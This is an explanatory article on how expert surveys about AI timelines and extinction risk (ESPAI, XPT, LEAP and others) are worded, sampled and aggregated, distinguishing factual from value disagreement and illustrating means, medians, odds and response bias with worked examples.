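# Aggregating Expert Surveys on AI Risk and Timelines: Separating Disagreement about Facts from Disagreement about Values

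## What the surveys ask and why their answers need aggregating

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence ask people who study, build or forecast AI systems when machines will match human workers, and how likely the result is to be a disaster for humanity. There are no past cases from which to calculate these figures, so the answers are judgements. They differ enormously. Within a single survey, some researchers put the risk of human extinction or something comparable near zero, and others put it at 100%. The public usually sees an aggregate, one number or curve that stands for many people's answers. Its value depends on who answered, what they were asked and how their answers were combined. The right way to combine them may depend on whether the respondents disagree about facts or about values.

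### Four surveys

The longest-running of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has sent it to researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. The first three rounds drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Invitations went to nearly 20,000 addresses, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, and about one in ten people replied. The survey covers the speed of AI progress, the chance of very good and very bad outcomes, and what respondents think people should do about the risks.

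The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) involved a smaller group for a longer time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, whom Hadshar, writing with the institute, divides into 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The participants worked through four stages of forecasting and debate on nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the superforecasters' record as one over short time horizons. That accuracy may not carry over to questions that run to 2100.

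Since June 2025 the same institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the early waves. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most LEAP questions concern things that someone can later look up, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, though the spring 2026 waves covered human-level AI and catastrophe.

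For the fourth survey, in February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security questioned people who planned to attend. The summit is an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. They estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, gave a date for human-level AI, and said where more money and effort should go. Most had presumably concluded long before that these risks deserve a career, so their answers are evidence of what safety leaders think, not of what AI researchers in general think.

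### The dates

ESPAI asks about two milestones, which AI Impacts defines by feasibility, not adoption. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio reports that, in the December 2024 answers, the chance of reaching each milestone hits 50% in 2042 for HLMI and in 2098 for FAOL.

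Each respondent gives several pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both dates are therefore years in which a combined curve crosses 50%, not the results of a majority vote.

The 56-year gap between the two milestones is odd. An occupation looks like a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The gap was even wider in the previous round, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a difference of 69 years. Portfolio adds that the survey's researchers cannot fully explain the gap, though definitions and wording probably contribute. A framing effect is a change in answers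 caused by how a question is put rather than by its subject.

Dates from the other surveys are no easier to compare with these. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047. A typical expert on the panel therefore gives AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and an even chance only some years later.

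The safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033, 65 years before ESPAI's date for FAOL. Their survey defined AGI as systems able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, which is close to the definition of FAOL. The lower threshold for automation and the fourteen months between the surveys explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

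All these forecasts are also going out of date, the ESPAI ones fastest. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser extent, AI experts had all underestimated it. The 2042 date is best read as what published researchers believed at the end of 2024.

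### The risk figures, and what a mean and a median are

The most quoted ESPAI question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Probability here means a degree of confidence from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain), not how often something has happened. In the December 2024 round, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to Portfolio.

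The *mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The *median* is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest. If five people guess that a drive will take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 140 minutes, the mean is 50 minutes, longer than four of the five guesses, and the median is 30. If the last person had said 300 minutes, the mean would have risen to 82 and the median would have stayed at 30.

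The ESPAI answers have the same lopsided shape. Hanania, a political commentator, cites the quartiles, the values that cut the ordered answers into four equal groups, as 1%, 10% (the median) and 25%. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or below, and another quarter answered between 25% and 100%. An answer of 80% can pull the mean up a long way, while an answer of 0.01% can hardly pull it down, because it is only about 10 points below the median. Both statistics are respectable, but reporting the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the headline figure, even though the answers are the same.

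The effect can be larger with dates, since a year has no upper limit. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older expert survey in which respondents could name any year from 2012 to 5000 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The median was 2040, but a few people picked very distant years, which pulled the mean to 2081.

The safety leaders' median risk estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Comparing them with the ESPAI researchers requires using the same statistic for both groups. The leaders' median is 15 percentage points above the researchers' median, and their mean is 16 points above the researchers' mean. Comparing the leaders' median with the researchers' mean would give a gap of about 7 points, while comparing the leaders' mean with the researchers' median would give 24.

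Even a matched comparison mixes different questions. The ESPAI question has no deadline, whereas the leaders' question stops at 2100 and names no cause, so a nuclear war that ended civilisation for good would count. The questions in the other two surveys, XPT and LEAP, differ even more. LEAP counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. XPT's figures for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes *The Economist*, and LEAP's come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

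| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, from AI | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
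| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 2100 | 10% | – |

The two 10% figures in the table are for different questions, so they do not show agreement. One is for extinction or disempowerment at any time, and the other is for the death of a tenth of humanity this century if AI has advanced very fast. In the XPT rows, experts and superforecasters answered the same question, so wording cannot explain why the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'.

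Although the ESPAI result depends on whether one uses the mean or the median, some of it is robust. The survey asks about extinction-like outcomes in more than one question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions gave similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. The answers can also be summarised without choosing a mean or median. Portfolio reports that, across three versions in the December 2024 round, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes and 26% gave at least 25%. Shares like these show more of the spread, but they don't give a decision-maker a single probability to use in a calculation.

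### Odds

Probabilities near zero are awkward to compare by subtraction. The step from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, and so is the step from 50% to 50.9%, but the first makes the event ten times as likely and the second changes almost nothing. *Odds* deal with this better. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

where *p* is the probability written as a fraction of one. A probability of 10% gives 0.1 / 0.9, or odds of 1 to 9. Even odds, 1 to 1, mean 50%. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds: odds of 1 to 4 are 0.25, and 0.25 / 1.25 is 20%. Odds have no ceiling. As a probability climbs from 99% to 99.9%, the odds go from 99 to 999, so near-certainty gets the same fine gradation as near-impossibility. Some methods of pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities for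 one event into a single probability, average odds (or their logarithms) instead of the probabilities themselves, and they can give very different results.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

What the researchers disagree about affects how much an outsider can learn from the ESPAI quartiles. Hanania's reaction to the quartiles, that the field "can't agree on anything", leaves an outsider with no guidance and may be too hasty.

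*Empirical disagreement* is disagreement about what is or will be true, which full knowledge of the facts would settle. For example, one researcher may expect HLMI by 2035 and another by 2070, and we will eventually learn whose forecast was closer.

*Normative disagreement*, or value disagreement, concerns what is good, acceptable or right, and it can remain even when everyone agrees on all the facts. For example, two people might agree that delaying a powerful AI system by a year would lower the risk of human extinction by one in a thousand, but would also result in a million deaths that new medicines would otherwise have prevented. They could still disagree about whether to delay the system. Further measurement would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about what would happen.

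ESPAI asks about preferences as well as forecasts. The December 2024 round asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. These percentages don't show whether researchers who prefer a slower pace expect more danger than their colleagues do, or expect the same danger and mind it more.

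Disagreement of either kind is also different from uncertainty. If every member of a panel put a risk at 50%, they would all agree and all be deeply unsure. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* disagree widely with one another and also express substantial uncertainty about their own forecasts. A single aggregate combines the two, so a reader who sees only that result cannot separate them.

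### Five experts

A small invented case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Five experts state the risk of a catastrophe from AI:

| Expert | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
| B | 1% | 1 to 99 |
| C | 5% | 1 to 19 |
| D | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| E | 60% | 3 to 2 |

E's probability is 600 times A's, and E's odds are about 1,500 times A's. This spread is wide but realistic, since a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 ESPAI answered 1% or below and a quarter answered 25% or above.

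Perhaps E thinks that advanced AI systems will escape human control and A thinks engineers will prevent it. Then one of them is much closer to the truth, and it makes sense to look for the combination of the five numbers that best predicts what will happen. But perhaps both foresee the same future, in which people live long and comfortable lives while machines make every important decision, and only E would call that a catastrophe. The table would contain the same numbers, but their average would not be a forecast of any one event.

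## Sorting survey questions into forecasts, value judgements and mixtures

The five experts' numbers are ambiguous because each expert decides what counts as a "catastrophe". A survey designer can catch this problem before anyone answers by applying two tests to each draft question.

- The *observer test*: could an observer with full knowledge of events mark the answer right or wrong?
- The *agreement test*: could two people who agreed on every fact still answer differently?

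Events can prove a forecast right or wrong, and people who agree on all the relevant facts have no reason to dispute it. If someone predicts that a bridge will open by June, the opening date shows whether they were right. Events can't settle a value judgement, such as whether the bridge is worth the spoiled view, and people who agree on every fact can still answer it differently. A *mixed question* depends on both a forecast and a value judgement. It is easy to mistake for a pure value judgement, because agreeing on the facts doesn't guarantee the same answer there either. A question contains a forecast if two people who want the same things could still answer it differently because they expect different things.

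Agreeing on every fact includes agreeing about the future, so two researchers who put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 at 20% and 70% do not yet agree on every fact, even if they have read the same papers. An observer can later check whether HLMI arrived by 2040, but that one outcome cannot show whether the 20% estimate was right, since 20% allows for either result. Given many such estimates, the observer can check the researchers' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

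Vague wording can also lead people to answer differently when they don't disagree about facts or values. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The respondents could all try the same public systems, so part of the split presumably comes from different readings of "a wide range", which a tighter definition would prevent.

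One LEAP question leaves little room for vagueness or values. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. METR's published measurements will show which group was closest.

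### Six ESPAI questions

Few ESPAI questions can be settled just by observing what happens. The question about the date of HLMI comes closest, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so an observer would need to know what people could have built as well as what they did build. Respondents should also assume that science continues without major disruption, so a war that halted research would void the forecast without proving it wrong.

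The question still involves a slight value judgement, because it requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and what makes one novelist or nurse better than another is partly a matter of taste. The instructions exclude aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous" and give jury service as the example, but respondents have to decide for themselves what else to exclude. Since HLMI requires every task, a single disputed one could delay it by many years. Even so, disagreement about dates is mostly about what machines will be able to do, so it is reasonable to treat the question as a forecast.

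The extinction question is a forecast, but its outcome is less clearly defined. Respondents give the probability that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Extinction is a matter of fact, but deciding which losses of power are as severe requires a judgement. AI Impacts explains in its methodology FAQ that it chose the broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people survive. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes when they had the chance.

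Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it does not specify how extinction would come about, what the AI could do or when it could do it. This complaint about vagueness is partly right, because without a deadline nobody can ever confirm an answer of 0%. But one of the three versions of the question has a deadline of 100 years, and another names a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A question can also be a pure forecast without naming a mechanism, just as a life insurer can estimate a customer's chance of dying without knowing the cause. The question does involve a value judgement, but that comes from the words "similarly severe".

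Values matter much more in the five-outcome question. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The best option is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them are outcomes that are good on balance, roughly neutral or bad on balance. The answers are probabilities, as in a forecast, but each respondent also decides which futures count as good, neutral or bad.

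Suppose two researchers both expect a 10% chance of extinction, a 30% chance that people live comfortably while machines run everything, and a 60% chance that people stay in charge. If the first considers the machine-run outcome extremely bad and the second considers it good on balance, the first will report a 40% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome and the second 10%, even though their forecasts are identical. The same problem affects the widely quoted result that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

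The question about concern is mixed in another way. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". Sandkühler and colleagues point out that a scenario might get a high rating because it is especially likely, disastrous or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons. In the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports, 83% thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for an AI system that causes a catastrophe. False information may have rated higher because deepfakes already exist, so the ranking doesn't show that researchers think deepfakes would do more damage.

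This also explains how ESPAI's finding is compatible with one that Portfolio cites from another study, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still name a more immediate concern when allowed only one answer.

ESPAI also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The answer depends on the respondent's values, but also on how dangerous they think AI is, whether they think the research works and how much of it they think is already being done. In the 2023 round, respondents were shown an argument that advanced AI may pursue goals that differ from ours, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and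 30% thought it less valuable. Evidently, respondents' beliefs about difficulty or timing also affected how valuable they thought the work was. In the December 2024 round, 72% wanted more safety research, but that majority could include both people who fear extinction and people who fear biased hiring software.

The table adds the question about the pace of AI progress, and an invented question for contrast.

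| Question | Could an observer mark it? | Could people who agree on every fact differ? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of HLMI | Yes, apart from disputes over "better" | Slightly | Forecast |
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Yes for extinction, partly for disempowerment | Yes, about disempowerment | Mostly forecast |
| Five outcomes of HLMI | Only after learning what the respondent counts as bad | Yes | Mixed |
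| Concern about scenarios | No | Yes | Mixed |
| Priority of safety research | No | Yes | Mixed |
| Most hopeful pace of progress | No | Yes | Mixed |
| Invented: would you accept a delay that costs a million lives and cuts extinction risk by one in a thousand? | No | Yes | Value judgement |

None of the six ESPAI questions is a pure value judgement. The invented question is one because it gives respondents the facts, so they have nothing to forecast.

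### "Extremely bad" and extinction

All respondents in 2023 answered the five-outcome question, and AI Impacts randomly gave each of them one of the three extinction questions. Comparing the two sets of answers provides a rough check on what respondents meant by "extremely bad".

| Wording, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
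| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Surprisingly, the figure for "extremely bad" outcomes is lower than the figure for extinction. Extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so the broader category should be at least as likely. Respondents also answer the five-outcome question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, which should raise the risk if it has any effect.

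Sandkühler and colleagues consider the answers close enough to suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or something like it. That is possible, but similar probabilities can cover different outcomes. Some respondents may consider permanent disempowerment merely "on balance bad", a category to which the average respondent gave 18%. If so, part of the gap between the answers reflects values.

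The gap between 38% and 47% could also have causes unrelated to values. In the five-outcome question, respondents can raise the probability of disaster only by lowering that of another outcome, whereas the extinction question asks for a single probability. The extinction question also comes at the end of the survey, after respondents have thought about other risks. Furthermore, answers to the different extinction questions are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall, but its mean was 3 points higher in 2023 and 5 points higher in 2022. If wording can produce an inconsistency that large, it could produce a good part of the gap.

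The gap has also changed too quickly to be a good measure of what researchers count as bad, which presumably did not change as much in fourteen months. In 2022 the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, close to the 15.7% for extinction or disempowerment from AI. A year later the mean for "extremely bad" had fallen to 9%, while the other had barely moved.

AI Impacts assigned the extinction questions at random, so the larger differences between wordings are not due to different kinds of people answering. The three-point gap between 38% and 41% could be chance. The median is 5% under three of the four wordings, so wording matters most for people with high estimates. The comparison cannot show how many researchers would find powerlessness tolerable. Matching each person's two answers would help, and the anonymised data are public. But someone who gave 20% to extinction or disempowerment and 5% to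 "extremely bad" might hold an unusual view of disempowerment or might have been inconsistent.

### The preferred pace of progress

Respondents to the pace question chose which speed of worldwide AI development over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". They assumed that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a rival would race ahead. In 2023, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. In December 2024, the shares were 34%, 29% and 34%. The slower camp stayed about the same size, but the share within it choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

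It is tempting to see two camps with opposite values here, one cautious and one impatient. But take someone who must choose between slower and faster progress, and who thinks that slowing down would make a catastrophe less likely and delay some benefits. Slower progress is the better choice when

(reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (how many times worse a catastrophe is than the delay) > 1

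The first term is a forecast and the second is largely a value judgement. Suppose Farah thinks that slowing down would cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points and that a catastrophe is 1,000 times worse than the delay. The product is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, so Farah chooses slower. Goran has the same values but expects a cut of only 0.05 points, which gives 0.5, so he chooses faster. Hana shares Farah's forecast but considers a catastrophe only 200 times worse than the delay, which gives 0.4, so she also chooses faster. Goran and Hana are indistinguishable in the results, although Goran would change his answer if evidence persuaded him of Farah's forecast, which Hana already accepts.

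The question also differs from one about policy. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* presents the 2023 answers as support for slower or faster development and relates them to the debate over a pause. Someone might feel most hopeful about slower development and still oppose a pause because they distrust the governments that would enforce it.

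The Cybernews poll did ask what should happen. Almost 40% of its respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, Playtech reports. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, puts the share who favour slowing or stopping that development at more than half. The gap between that share and ESPAI's 34% is weak evidence of a large swing towards caution since 2024, because the poll offered the option of stopping, concerned only frontier systems, and had 103 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Even a real swing could come from new forecasts rather than changed values, given how fast AI has advanced since then.

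### Splitting a mixed question

The remedy for a mixed question is to ask for the forecast and the value judgement separately. For the five-outcome question, the designer would begin by replacing "extremely bad" and the other labels with descriptions of what happens:

1. A century after HLMI, no humans are alive.
2. Humans are alive and at least as healthy and rich as today, but AI systems control governments, armies and large companies, and people cannot take control back.
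3. Humans are alive, at least as healthy and rich as today, and still in control.
4. None of these.

Respondents would divide 100% among the four. Then they would rate how good or bad each of the three described futures would be for humanity if it happened. If they used the original five labels, analysts could reconstruct each person's answer to the original question by adding up the probabilities that person gave to the futures they labelled extremely bad.

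Below are some possible answers from Farah, Goran and Hana. All three call extinction extremely bad and continued human control good. They also assign no probability to "none of these", which keeps the example small.

| | Extinction | Comfortable but powerless | People in control | Label for "comfortable but powerless" | "Extremely bad" in the original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 10% | 30% | 60% | Extremely bad | 40% |
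| Goran | 10% | 30% | 60% | On balance good | 10% |
| Hana | 40% | 5% | 55% | On balance good | 40% |

Farah and Hana seem to agree on the original question, and Goran looks like the optimist. The split version shows that Farah and Goran have identical forecasts and differ only about the value of a comfortable life without power. Hana's estimate of the risk of extinction is four times as high as theirs.

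Researchers at MIT tried something similar on a large scale in a study published in June 2026, in which 272 experts judged how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An observer could count the deaths and the dollars, but not the damage to democracy. The definition also contains a value judgement. Taken literally, putting a million deaths and $100 billion in the same category values each death at $100,000, a figure many of the experts would presumably reject. But all the experts used the same thresholds, and readers can see what they were.

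MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides responsibility for AI risks into obligation, capability and causal influence. Obligation is a value judgement about what an actor "should proactively lead", while capability concerns the actor's skills and resources, and causal influence concerns its part in causing the harm. Two experts who disagree about whether governments are responsible can then find out whether they disagree about what governments should do or about what governments can do.

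Another approach is to leave the description loose and let people judge it later. LEAP did this with a set of scenarios for 2030, by asking what share of its panellists would eventually say that a given scenario fitted best. An observer can count those votes, but the expected share isn't the probability that the scenario comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute itself first reported the result as a probability. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the corrected wording, which says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the "rapid" scenario fits best. Someone could expect that and still be sure that progress will not be rapid.

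Splitting a question makes the survey longer. The version above needs seven entries instead of five, and a list of ten futures would need more than twenty. ESPAI already takes a median of about 16 minutes, and it is that short only because most questions go to a random subset of respondents. If a question takes twice as long and the total time is fixed, half as many people can answer it. For the loss-of-control question, that would mean about 330 answers instead of 661, and the margin of error on a result near 50% would grow from 3.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

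The answers also lose precision. No list covers every future, and the probability assigned to "none of these" has no usable rating, because it could mean paradise or famine. Longer lists reduce that probability but require estimates of many small probabilities, which people make badly and which are sensitive to the answer format. Short descriptions omit details that affect the rating, such as whether the comfortable but powerless people are free to move or have children, and respondents will make different assumptions about these details. AI Impacts already has test respondents talk through its questions, which would catch some of these problems, though a few questions can't be fixed by rewording.

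Finally, answers to a split question would not be comparable with earlier answers to the original. AI Impacts has kept most of its questions nearly identical since 2016 so that it can measure change. It could still measure change by giving the old version to a random half of respondents and the new version to the rest, but each version would have a smaller sample.

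## Choosing respondents and wording probability questions

Even when a forecast question is well worded, the result depends on who answers it and on the form in which they give their numbers. Either of these choices, made before any aggregation, can change the result more than choosing between a mean and a median does.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so survey designers have to choose respondents for other qualifications. ESPAI goes to people who publish AI research. Sandkühler and colleagues argue that these people are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology, but concede that they may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Superforecasters are stronger in those two areas but less familiar with the technology. Safety researchers have spent the most time studying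 the risk, though many took up the work because they already thought it was high. Staff at the leading laboratories see new systems before anyone else, but their careers depend on those systems.

On the same XPT question, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts. So unfamiliarity with the other group's arguments probably doesn't explain the gap.

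The make-up of a mixed panel can therefore decide its result. Suppose that every expert on a panel of 100 says 3% and every superforecaster says 0.38%. If 51 of the panelists are experts, the median is 3%. Replacing two of them with superforecasters cuts the median to 0.38%, about an eighth of its previous value, but lowers the mean only from 1.72% to 1.66%. The median is still usually the safer statistic when a few people give odd answers.

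Surveying whoever turns up is riskier still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University that used a version of the ESPAI extinction question. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5% and its median fell between 40% and 60%, far above the researchers' mean of 16.2% and median of 5% in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than people who don't. But the audience also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, saw the word "unimpeded" added to the question, and answered more than two years later, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from who attended.

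Selection can also affect dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. These researchers would tend to give early dates, whatever they think of the danger.

### Who answered ESPAI

For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses. They had published in 2023 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, and AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis.

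A response rate of 10% is not unusual for a large survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. An ordinary response rate can still produce a biased sample, because researchers who fear AI may be more likely to respond than those who don't take the subject seriously.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put a size on this worry in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, Christiano reasoned, the true share would be only about 20%. In general, if a share *s* of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to respond,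 the share among everyone invited is

s / (s + k(1 − s))

In the December 2024 round, *s* was 51%. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the corrected share would be 26%. About one in five of the worried researchers would have replied, compared with one in fifteen of the others. The median would fall from 10% to the answer now at the 33rd percentile, which is between 1% and 10%. A bias that strong would make the headline median too high, but about a quarter of researchers would still see at least a 10% chance of disaster.

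AI Impacts thinks the real bias is much smaller, mainly because of evidence from the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried.

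Some people may have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried different affiliations and logos on the invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though this was not a careful experiment. AI Impacts also looked up the demographic details of many non-respondents. Women responded only 66% as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. But they make up about a tenth of the population, so even a ten-point difference between their average estimate and men's would shift the overall mean by only a third of a point. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher risk estimates and also responded less often, which lowers the overall estimate.

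The most convincing check is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so activists cannot have produced that figure. But worried respondents could still have raised the mean, or the share of people above 10%. The check also misses researchers who have thought hard about the risk, dismissed it, and now ignore surveys about the future. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Only twelve did, too few to settle anything, and two of them cited consequences they expect from such research and want to prevent. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than the usual $50 and estimate the effect.

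Many researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, never receive an invitation to the survey because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks these researchers are probably under-represented.

*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects very high estimates from three researchers who work or have worked at AI laboratories. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three spoke publicly, and their views may differ from those of a typical employee.

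The likely effect on dates is clearer, because the heads of the leading laboratories expect much more progress than LEAP's median expert does. They also have products to sell, however. Inviting laboratory staff in proportion to their numbers might hardly change ESPAI's aggregates. If they rose from 2% to 6% of respondents, and their risk estimates averaged 20 percentage points above everyone else's, the mean would rise by 0.8 percentage points. Their underrepresentation matters most to readers who would give inside knowledge extra weight, and those readers would need a separate figure for laboratory staff.

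### People who decline to give a number

ESPAI respondents rarely skip a question, but researchers who think such numbers are meaningless may never have started the survey. A poll by the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* did include some of these researchers. It asked 50 researchers and experts how likely it was that advanced AI would cause, before 2050, human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's summary of the poll, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, describes three camps. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group replied that too little is known to make an estimate.

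Leaving out the third group is easy, but it means assuming that its members would have answered like everyone else. Suppose 20 of the 50 had declined, and 12 of the remaining 30 had given at least a 10% chance. The newspaper could have reported a share of 40%. But the share among all 50 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 20 would have given at least a 10% chance, to 64%, if all of them would have.

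In a small panel, one refusal can change the result. The five invented experts, whose estimates run from A's 0.1% to E's 60%, have a median of 5% and a mean of 17.2%. If A declines to answer, the median rises to 12.5% and the mean to 21.5%. If E declines instead, the median falls to 3% and the mean to 6.5%.

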